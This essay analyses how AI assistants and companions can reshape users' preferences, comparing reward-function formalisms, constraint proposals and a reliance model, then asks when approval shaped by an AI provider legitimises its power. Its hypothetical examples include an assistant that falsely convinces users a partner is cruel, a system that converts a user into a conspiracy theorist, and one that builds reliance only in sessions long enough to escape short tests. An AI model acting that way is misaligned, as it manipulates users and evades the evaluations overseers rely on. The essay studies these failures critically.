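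Later regret adds information that a rating can't contain, because by then the person has seen some of the consequences. But regret can also mislead, since someone may regret an honest message only because it started an argument. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants partly wished that his relationship with a companion had never happened, and others felt ashamed after friends or strangers mocked such relationships. Their regret may come partly from other people's scorn as well as from their own values.

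Suppose that three assistants each help 100 people to write a message ending a relationship:

| What the assistant does | Thumbs-up that day | Regret a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the message at once | 90 | 30 |
| First asks what the person wants to say | 70 | 10 |
| Convinces the person, falsely, that the partner is cruel | 95 | 2 |

A developer who compared only the first two assistants would see from users' regret that the more popular one was worse. But the third does best on both measures, because the people it deceived still believe what it told them. They might well pass Bruckner's reflection test too. Regret is often good evidence that something went wrong, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing did. Finding the fault in the third assistant would require checking whether the partners really were cruel.

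Ruth likes her AI companion and has no regrets. She would probably feel this way whether it had been good for her or had persuaded her that her friends weren't worth the trouble. She could learn more by calling one of them and asking for that friend's side of the story.

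## Can a test for acceptable preference change be written into an AI system?

Ratings and regret can both miss the harm an assistant does, so developers might instead give it a rule about which changes in people's preferences it may cause. Several researchers have tried to express such a rule mathematically, which requires them to specify exactly whose preferences count.

### One person, several reward functions

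Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, which scores each action the system might take in each situation. They generally treat the user's reward function as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats it as something the system can change. The paper's model tracks the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions may change either or both, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

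The developer has to choose which self's scores the system should add up. One option is to use the initial self throughout. A developer does roughly this by learning a user's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them for a long time. A second option is to let the current self score each moment as it happens, which is close to how a recommender system maximises clicks over many visits. The third is to let the final self score everything that has happened. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

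They illustrate the danger with Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob scores seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would score seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each round. Over two rounds, converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three rounds, converting him gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30, so the system converts him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

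### A user who could come to prefer a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot's user has two possible selves. Self A wants friends, and self B is content with the chatbot. The chatbot can introduce her to people, soothe her or do nothing, and the two selves score these actions as follows:

| | Introduce her to people | Soothe her | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Self B | 3 | 9 | 5 |

She starts as A. Soothing turns her into B, and the other two actions leave her as she is. For now, suppose the chatbot acts only once.

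If her initial self, A, is the judge, the chatbot introduces her to people, because A gives that option the highest score. If her final self is the judge, the chatbot soothes her, because she would then become B and score the soothing 9, whereas after an introduction she would still be A and score it 8. This assumes that scores from different selves can be compared.

If the current self is the judge, the answer depends on how long the relationship lasts. Introducing her to people every evening for *n* evenings scores 8*n*. Soothing her every evening scores 2 on the first evening and 9 on each later one. Both total 56 after seven evenings, and soothing leads 65 to 64 after eight. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the change is permanent and the new self gives higher scores on average, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. But looking only a short way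 ahead isn't always safer. Clickbait brings immediate rewards, and a system has to look further ahead to detect the loss of users' trust.

The initial self gives the most attractive answer here, but only because the user starts as A. If the provider first recorded Ruth's preferences when she was forty, her initial self would be B, and the companion would go on soothing her even if she began to miss her friends. Following an initial self can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and then keep encouraging him to write.

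### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious test. A system may follow a plan only if every self the person could become would score it at least as highly as inaction:

score of the plan, by self θ ≥ score of inaction, by self θ, for every θ

If several plans pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. The test compares each self's score for a plan only with that same self's score for inaction, so it never compares A's scores with B's.

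In the example, introducing the user to people raises A's score from 4 to 8 but lowers B's from 5 to 3. Soothing her raises B's score from 5 to 9 but lowers A's from 4 to 2. Only doing nothing passes, and it always will, because the test compares each option with doing nothing.

It is strange that B can veto the introduction, since the user isn't B and will become B only if the chatbot soothes her. B has a veto because the test counts every self the system could bring about. If the developer removed soothing from the chatbot's options, B would no longer count and the chatbot could introduce the user to people. Giving a system more ways to change people may therefore reduce the ways it is permitted to help them.

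The test does sometimes permit action. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

Even in the friendship example, only inaction passes because the chatbot has to choose a single action. If it instead has two evenings, it can introduce her to people on one and soothe her on the other. A gives this plan 8 + 2 = 10, compared with 8 for doing nothing on both evenings, and B gives it 3 + 9 = 12, compared with 10. The plan passes, although it turns her into B and both selves have scored only the evenings, not that change.

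The same table could describe a gambler. Self A scores the assistant's booking of casino trips at 8 and its attempts to talk him out of going at 2. Those attempts turn him into B, who has given up gambling and scores them at 9. Many people would want the final self to decide in this case but not in the previous case, even though every number is the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising but would be glad of the nudges once she had started. A rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can't treat the two cases differently. A developer could add the information that exercise is healthy and conspiracy theories are false, but the rule would then include a content test.

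### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the veto test would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They think AI systems will inevitably change what people want, so they try to limit how. They treat preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five requirements:

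1. Inner coherence: the total conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what has happened.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: the system must not, on average, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
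5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second requirement has a weakness because it relies on the preferences she has at the end, so the more completely a system adapts her to what it does, the more easily it passes. One could measure her dissatisfaction by subtracting the score she gives to what happened from the score she gives to the best alternative. If the chatbot soothes her, she becomes B, who gives soothing 9 and would not have preferred anything else, so her dissatisfaction is 0. If the chatbot does nothing, she is still A, who gives that 4 but would have given 8 to an introduction, so her dissatisfaction is 4. With a limit of 3, the chatbot could soothe her but couldn't leave her alone.

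Kanwal and Tran mention that a test could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. If the period included the first evening, A's dissatisfaction with soothing would count, at 8 − 2 = 6. But a gambler's early dissatisfaction would then count equally against an assistant that was helping him stop.

### Would the other constraints catch it?

A test of inner coherence would detect a partial change. If Ruth prefers her companion every evening but still values friendship above almost anything, her preference conflicts with her values. If she also stops valuing friendship, the conflict ends. A more complete adaptation passes Bovens's test of coherent preferences in the same way. The limit on conflict could even favour the companion over her friends. Suppose that adapting Ruth causes 1 unit of conflict a week for ten weeks, while helping her keep her friends causes 0.2 units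 a week for two years, because part of her always wants a quiet evening. The totals are 10 and about 21, so a limit of 15 would allow the system to adapt her but not to help her keep her friends.

If somebody could establish the truth, a test of epistemic integrity would catch a companion that falsely told her that her friends didn't care about her, but it would miss one that changed her with accurate remarks about how tiring her friends were.

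Empowerment under uncertainty should lead an AI companion to preserve a user's friendships while it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this principle. Its effect also weakens as the system becomes more confident about what she wants. A fully adapted user gives very consistent signals, so the system would be most confident about the person it had changed most.

Bounded influence is the most promising of the five. If A counts as 0 and B as 1, and the user would have stayed at 0 without the chatbot, then soothing moves her a distance of 1, which a limit of 0.3 would forbid. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula for this limits how far she is from the baseline at each moment, so it would catch slow changes too. However, the formula compares expected preferences, so it would miss a chatbot that had a one-in-four chance of turning her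 into B, because that moves her expected position by only 0.25.

This constraint also treats good and bad changes alike. Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter version, which forbids any change that wouldn't have happened without the system. It gives the right answer for the user who starts as A, since introductions leave her as she is, but it would stop a therapy chatbot from changing someone's outlook for the better. Bounded influence allows some change, but it would have protected Ruth much better at twenty-five than it does now. At forty she is already B, so a companion that helped her want her friends again would soon reach the limit, while one that left her as she was would never come near it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough when people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination.

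### Influence that grows with use

A developer who checks a system only at launch may miss influence that builds up later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. He represents reliance by ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it changes like this:

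new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)

Here η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and δ is 0, someone who starts by ignoring the system follows it 14 per cent of the time after 15 messages and 63 per cent after 100. Oberman's example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions less and less, and after a year can't reconstruct the route alone.

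The system in this model is rewarded for users' approval, and people who rely on it more also approve of it more. In the numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. The first such message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. These later gains total about 0.097 in a fifteen-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a sixteen-round session. The system's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in fifteen-round sessions but to start doing so in sixteen-round ones, so a tester who tried only short sessions would find nothing wrong.

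Oberman shows that a one-time check at launch can't prevent this, because the conversation later changes what the check measured. He compares two other safeguards. An outside cap on reliance limits how much more control a person can lose, but if the cap leaves room for reliance to grow, the system still has an incentive to increase it. Wiping the memory of the relationship often enough removes that incentive, but someone who trusts the system from the start could still lose a lot of control in one session. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened. If Ruth turned down a job on her companion's advice, wiping its memory wouldn't get the job back. She would also keep her own memories, and her trust might return quickly, as the evidence that some companion users came to see a generic chatbot more like their own companion suggests.

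The model covers only how far people follow advice, and Oberman leaves changes in what they want to future work. It therefore describes someone who still wants to see her friends but stays in because her companion tells her to. A limit on preference change could still fail in a similar way. If the provider compared Ruth's preferences each month with her preferences the month before, a shift of 0.05 would always pass a limit of 0.3, but after twenty months she would have moved all the way from A to B.

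### Preferences about being changed

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express what people think about having their preferences changed. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one self to another. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference that such a score might include. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, and a "preference-change preference" is about how they form. Ruth might wish she cared less about the council's quarrels but still object to a feed that secretly made her care less. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument about covert influence to support taking such objections seriously.

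Scores of this kind could separate the lonely user from the gambler. Suppose that B, on learning how the chatbot changed her, takes 3 points off her score for soothing. Soothing drops from 9 to 6, so judging by the final self now selects introductions, which score 8. The gambler, who had asked for help, might add 3 points instead. But this works only if B still objects to being changed. If the chatbot also removed that objection, soothing would score 9 again.

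A developer could avoid that by recording A's objection at the start and treating it as binding. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Holding her to the first instruction seems right for an evening but absurd for thirty years. A developer would have to decide when the instruction lapses and how strong a later wish must be to override it. Franklin and colleagues think that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

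An alternative is to ask what Alice would want if she were calm, well informed and had plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions themselves express meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives. A programmer would face the regress problem here and have to choose where to stop.

### What someone still has to decide

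All these proposals need a baseline, and a powerful provider may control it. In the friendship example, doing nothing was worth 4 to A and 5 to B. Suppose the provider closes the café and the clubs where people meet, so that doing nothing is worth only 1 to either self, while the other scores stay the same. Soothing now passes the veto test, because A gives it 2 and B gives it 9. Introductions pass too, and since each self prefers a different plan, the test leaves the choice open. The provider would have made soothing acceptable by making life without it worse. To prevent this, someone would have to work out what the user's life would be like if the provider hadn't closed those places.

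Inaction is hard to define for a feed, since a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Someone also has to decide whether the earlier or the later self's standpoint counts. The earlier self has a good claim if the system manipulated her, and the later self does if she learned something. Developers could let users choose, but they would have to decide when to ask, since asking Ruth at forty would get B's answer.

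Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances open, along with the way to measure distance between preferences. A provider could set the limit on influence at 0.3 because of evidence about harm, or because its current product scores 0.29. Carroll and colleagues note that these problems arise even for a system whose designers care only about users' welfare, and that real systems also face commercial pressures. It would be better if someone other than the provider set the limits, but Oberman observes about caps on influence that the people who run an institution also use these systems. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that arrangements lose legitimacy when the people they affect have no meaningful control over the decisions, so users would also need a say. In Ruth's country the government owns the provider, so an official who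 set the limits would be regulating his own employer.

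## When should contentment count as endorsement of a power?

An official who regulated his own employer could still point out that Ruth approves of the government he works for. How far her approval helps him depends on whether he offers it as evidence that she is doing well, as evidence that the government is just, or as her permission for it to rule.

### Evidence and permission

Adaptation weakens Ruth's approval least when we use it as evidence that she is doing well. If doing well just means feeling content, adaptation hardly weakens this evidence, because she is content, whatever the cause. If doing well also means having friends, useful work and some say in how the town is run, her approval is evidence of only part of it. Asking her specific questions can help us learn about the rest. People in smoggy Chinese cities still judged the air fairly accurately after getting used to the pollution,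 and Ruth could similarly say how often she sees a friend.

Ruth's approval is weaker evidence that the government is just. Jayamma knew what the kiln paid her, but her sense of what she was owed seems to have adapted to that wage. Justice also depends on how the government treats other people. If it mistreats a religious minority, Ruth may not know, or she may approve. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999; first published 1971), Rawls imagines a majority who find some religious or sexual practice so abhorrent that the mere thought of it enrages them. A utilitarian has to weigh their anger against the harm of repression, but Rawls gives it no weight against equal liberty, however intense or widespread it is.

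Permission authorizes an act but isn't evidence of anything. A patient who agrees to an operation authorizes it even if it turns out to be a mistake, but a surgeon who lied to get her agreement didn't have her permission, even if he cured her. Permission therefore depends on whether she could have refused and whether the decision was really hers. Adaptation can keep a decision from really being someone's own, but Ruth's answer to the pollster wasn't permission in any case, because she had no way to refuse. The government would have gone on ruling whatever she told him.

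Philosophers disagree about how much permission matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Locke wanted people to consent to a government when it is founded and also later, as they judge how it performs. But some of his readers think he treated a lack of consent only as a sign that a government was illegitimate, which would make permission a kind of evidence again. Thomas Hobbes thought that a ruler people promise to obey under threat is just as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, provided the ruler protects them. If a promise made out of fear is good enough, Ruth's comfortable acceptance should be too. Anyone who thinks that threats invalidate consent has to say whether comfort can also invalidate it.

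### What one person's approval is worth

Suppose we think it equally likely that a country has good rulers or bad ones. We ask one citizen, chosen at random, and she approves of them. Under good rule, 85 per cent of people would approve. Under bad rule people adapt, so 80 per cent would approve. The chance that the rulers are good, given her answer, is:

(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.515

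Her approval raises our confidence that the government is good from 50 per cent to about 51.5. If only 30 per cent of people would approve under a bad government, the same answer would raise it to about 74 per cent. She may be equally sincere and thoughtful in both cases, but her answer is stronger evidence in the second because people under a bad government would probably have answered differently.

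When people adapt, disapproval loses less of its value as evidence than approval does. If she had said that she disapproved, the chance of good rule would fall to 43 per cent in the first case, where people adapt, and to 18 per cent in the second. In the first case, a complaint therefore lowers our estimate by about 7 points, while approval raises it by only 1.5. A ruler there who wants to know how he is doing should pay most attention to the people who complain, although 15 per cent would complain under good rule too.

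Asking more people solves the problem if we know that the approval rates are exactly 85 per cent under good rule and 80 per cent under bad rule. Suppose we ask 1,000 people separately and 850 approve. That result is more than 4,000 times as likely under good rule as under bad rule, because small differences add up over many answers.

But we don't know the approval rates under good and bad governments. To find them, we would have to sort governments into good and bad without relying on approval, and then find bad ones whose subjects had similar incomes, feeds and companions. Suppose we know that 85 per cent of people approve of a good government, but think a bad one is equally likely to get 80 or 85 per cent. If we interview the whole nation and exactly 85 per cent approve, the chance that the government is good rises only from 50 to 67 per cent. More interviews can't raise it further, because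 they measure how many people approve, not how many would have approved of a worse government. List experiments can correct the total for answers given out of fear, but they can't measure approval under a worse government either.

A ruler can also change that rate. Each improvement to a companion that makes people content under bad rule makes their approval weaker evidence of good government. If a bad government could get 95 per cent approval and a good one only 85, approval would even count slightly against the government, lowering our confidence that it is good from 50 per cent to 47.

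### Reasons to count adapted approval

Ruth's enjoyment of her evenings has value even though her government arranged them. But the government deserves credit only for the difference it made. Ruan proposes a theory of value for highly automated economies in which an arrangement is worth what it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with a credible account of what would have happened without it. Suppose Ruth rates her life at 7. She would have rated it at 6 with no income from the provider, and at 8 if the engineering firms had stayed open. If the firms failed on their own, the provider raised her rating by one point. If the government closed them, it lowered her rating by one point, although she is just as content in both cases.

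Rawls gives a more fundamental reason to count approval that a government has produced. He describes a "well-ordered" society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that everyone else does too, and can see that the main institutions satisfy them. People who grow up there come to want to act justly and to help maintain those institutions. Rawls thinks a conception of justice is seriously defective if it can't produce this desire. So if we discounted all approval that a government's own institutions produced, we would have to discount the support of citizens in a perfectly just society.

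Rawls accepts that people may distrust their moral feelings once they learn where those feelings came from. He imagines someone whose scruples feel like inhibitions he can't explain, and who wonders whether they are only a product of his childhood and social class. Rawls agrees that if nobody could say more for these scruples, the man would have no reason to let them govern his life. But in a well-ordered society, people could explain how he acquired them and show him that he would have chosen the principles behind them in the original position, an imagined choice in which nobody knows their own place in society. His teachers would have given him reasons as soon as he was old enough to follow them. Rawls therefore denies that a sense of justice in such a society is "a compulsive psychological mechanism cleverly installed by those in authority".

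Rawls says that everyone in a well-ordered society knows what its principles are and why they accept them. This rules out Plato's "Noble Lie", a myth that rulers would tell citizens to make them accept their places. Rawls's requirement resembles Colburn's test, because support that rests on the lie could not survive if people found out the truth. A state-funded civics lesson can pass if it is honest.

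Ruth's government can't simply use this argument. Rawls uses the original position to decide which institutions are just, and then asks whether they would win people's support. He thinks stable support counts in favour of a conception of justice but isn't decisive. An unjust government might have equally loyal subjects, so a government can't show that it is just by pointing to its subjects' loyalty.

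According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls also came to accept, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that people in modern societies will continue to have reasonable disagreements about religion and philosophy. They might still agree on a constitution. But if almost everybody in Ruth's country approved of almost everything the provider did, it would be worth asking why they had stopped disagreeing.

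Another reason to count adapted approval is that discounting it can silence people. If a critic may dismiss Ruth's answer because the provider influenced her, he could dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, which is the sort of paternalism Khader tries to avoid. One safeguard is to remember that discounted approval isn't disapproval. If Ruth's answer moves us only to 51.5 per cent, we have learned almost nothing, so a rebel can't claim that she is secretly on his side. The critic should also be ready to discount complaints that a rival power has produced.

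Doubting that Ruth's approval shows much about the government doesn't justify taking away her vote or counting it for less than anyone else's. Rawls makes a similar distinction about people who act on a mistaken conscience. He thinks we don't have to treat their judgment as correct or always let them act on it, but we must respect them as persons and limit their actions only in ways allowed by principles we share with them.

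### Whether good results are enough

Some philosophers think that a government's right to rule depends on its results, so neither approval nor consent matters in itself. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) takes a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to people who are good for them, and applies it to political power. He thinks that someone has a moral right to exercise political power only to the extent that giving her this right leads to the best consequences overall. On his view, nobody is born with a right to rule or to have an equal say. Arneson calls himself a democrat, so he isn't defending dictators.

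Brinkmann (2024) also argues in *An instrumentalist theory of political legitimacy* that power is justified mainly by its outcomes. According to *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann* (2025), he thinks the outcome that matters is justice, and that consent and democracy are valuable only as ways to achieve it. He allows that a government could be legitimate even if its subjects had no duty to obey it.

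If these instrumentalists are right, Ruth's approval does not help justify her government. The government may rule even if she hates it, as long as it produces the best results, and her approval can't make up for worse ones. Her approval might still be useful, but only as a means of keeping order or as evidence of the government's results.

This view is harder for the provider to satisfy than it first appears, because Arneson asks for the best consequences, not just good ones. A government that raises Ruth's income by 20 per cent while output per head grows tenfold would have to show that no available alternative would do better. An instrumentalist doesn't need Ruth's permission, but that makes reliable evidence of the results more important. If the main evidence is the approval of people whose information comes from the provider, we again learn almost nothing from each answer.

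*Raz on Authority and Democracy* presents a common objection to instrumentalism. Governments coerce people, and many philosophers think that coercion needs a justification that could in principle be given to every individual. A good national average doesn't give a man in the poorest village a reason to obey. An instrumentalist could tell him that every other policy would have left somebody even worse off. If this is true, it may justify the policy to him, but it doesn't explain why these particular people should choose it.

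The philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between just and legitimate states fits this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes protects all its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be one without being the other. The objection seems strongest where people could choose their rulers without losing the good results. If choosing them would really lead to famine or civil war, the man in the village might accept the results as reason enough.

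### When a power produces its own approval

Like a pupil who marks his own exam, a government that produces its own approval may deserve it, but the approval doesn't show that anyone else has judged the government.

Being able to coerce people can't by itself give anyone the right to do it. The critical theory principle in Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) therefore discounts people's acceptance of a coercive power if the power itself produced that acceptance.

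He thinks the principle is sound, but it is hard to decide when a power has "produced" someone's acceptance in the relevant sense. He finds the principle easiest to apply when people at the bottom of a racial or sexual hierarchy accept the usual excuses for it. The excuses are false or irrelevant, so their truth can't explain why people believe them, and the people at the bottom don't benefit from believing them.

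Ruth's case is harder because her companion was a gift. But in the *Truth and Truthfulness* version, the test is whether somebody's power is the sole reason she accepts a claim. That doesn't require coercion, so it could cover a companion that persuaded her to trust the government.

Ruth's case may also involve more coercion than it seems to. Aytac starts from a narrow idea of coercion, but it includes imposing prohibitively high costs on people as well as threatening them. If Ruth would lose her income by leaving the provider, this loss may help explain why she accepts the provider, even if nobody has ever mentioned it to her. Similarly, Aytac argues that a state that uses compulsory schools for indoctrination relies on its power to punish parents who keep their children at home, even if the lessons are gentle.

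Ruth's contentment also doesn't relieve the government of the need to justify itself. Williams argues that this need arises whenever one party coerces another and claims that it would be wrong to fight back. A state does this whenever it claims authority over someone, so it owes a justification even to people who have never asked for one. If their approval doesn't count, the government may still be legitimate, but its justification has to rest on something other than their approval.

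### Three ways to pay the same dividend

Imagine three countries in which machines do nearly all the work and Ruth receives the same monthly income.

In one case, a citizens' fund pays Ruth. Citizens elect the fund's board, and they can read its accounts and vote to change the payment. Ruth can use rival services, move abroad or campaign against the board without losing her income.

In another, a closed company pays her. Nobody outside it chooses the directors or sees the accounts, and it can stop her income at any time. Other firms supply her news and entertainment.

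In the last case, a combined provider pays her. It is as closed as the company, and it also runs the feeds and companions, as in Ruth's own country.

In each country, Ruth says she approves of whoever pays her. Suppose 85 per cent of people would say the same wherever the managers were good. The table uses invented figures for how many would say it if the managers were bad.

| | Citizens' fund | Closed company | Combined provider |
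|---|---|---|---|
| Can she find out whether it could pay more? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly, and it chooses most of what she reads |
| Can she leave and keep her income? | Yes | No | No, and she would lose her companion too |
| Can she help replace the managers? | Yes | No | No |
| Process test | Probably passes | Unclear | Fails, or nobody can tell |
| Content test | Passes if she also has other basic opportunities | Fails on political control | Fails on political control, and perhaps on friendship |
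| Approval if the managers are bad | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that they are good, given her approval | 74% | 59% | 51.5% |

The questions in the first three rows draw on conditions that Ruan thinks an economy should meet: informed choice, freedom from manipulation, and the ability to leave, to contest decisions, and to revise one's aims. Ruan argues that the same technology can be worth more or less to people depending on who owns it and how they share what it produces. That fits these three countries, which have the same machines and payments.

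Ruth's approval of the citizens' fund largely passes both the process test and the content test. The fund caused her approval by paying her, but she can know this, compare other policies and still approve. If she votes for the board when she could have voted against it, she also gives a kind of permission that she can't give by answering a poll. But citizens might vote to close the schools and spend the savings on a larger dividend, and a generation later few children might want to study. This would fail a content test even if every election had been fair. Someone would have to judge how far voters may trade away their children's opportunities.

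The tests can conflict in the case of the closed company. Ruth may approve of it only because it pays well, and if nobody has misled her, that approval can pass a process test. It would still fail a content test like Nussbaum's, because her list includes control over one's political surroundings. Ruan holds that being able to contest decisions is part of what makes an arrangement valuable, so Ruth lacks something even if she would never contest one. Arneson would ask what difference that ability makes to the results.

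If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the directors cut Ruth's income, there is a 45 per cent chance that they do so at least once in thirty years. If voters could usually prevent this, an instrumentalist would have a reason to prefer the citizens' fund too. People will still disagree about how much a say is worth when the payments are reliable. The most reasonable view seems to be that Ruth's approval is a good reason to keep paying her, but doesn't give the directors permission to decide alone.

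The tests again give the same answer about the combined provider, this time that Ruth's approval should not count as endorsement. To pass a process test, she would need to reflect fairly and have contact with alternatives, but the provider chooses most of the information she would reflect on. Williams thinks free speech matters first of all because citizens need to know whether their state can justify its power to them. A combined provider could keep them from finding out by showing the relevant speech to very few people, without banning any of it.

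Trivedi and colleagues expect people to resist or withdraw from arrangements they come to see as illegitimate. That would normally put some pressure on a bad provider, but this provider also influences whether people see the arrangement as illegitimate.

Even here, some people's approval may be sound. The man whose daughter the hospital saved still has a good reason to be grateful, and a retired engineer may know enough about the machines to judge how well the provider runs them. Telling every satisfied user that she has been deceived would be insulting and probably false. But an outsider who sees only that 85 per cent approve can't tell how many have such reasons.

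The hardest case for these tests may be one in which citizens choose the combined provider themselves. Suppose the voters who control the citizens' fund decide, after a long and open debate, to let it run the feeds and companions as well. Their decision seems to count as their own. Thirty years later, elections still take place, but most voters have grown up with companions run by the fund's board, which they are supposed to oversee, and the board wins every time. The original vote can't settle whether this later approval counts. For it to count, the later voters would need to be able to hear the case against the board from someone it doesn't control, and to vote it out without losing their income.
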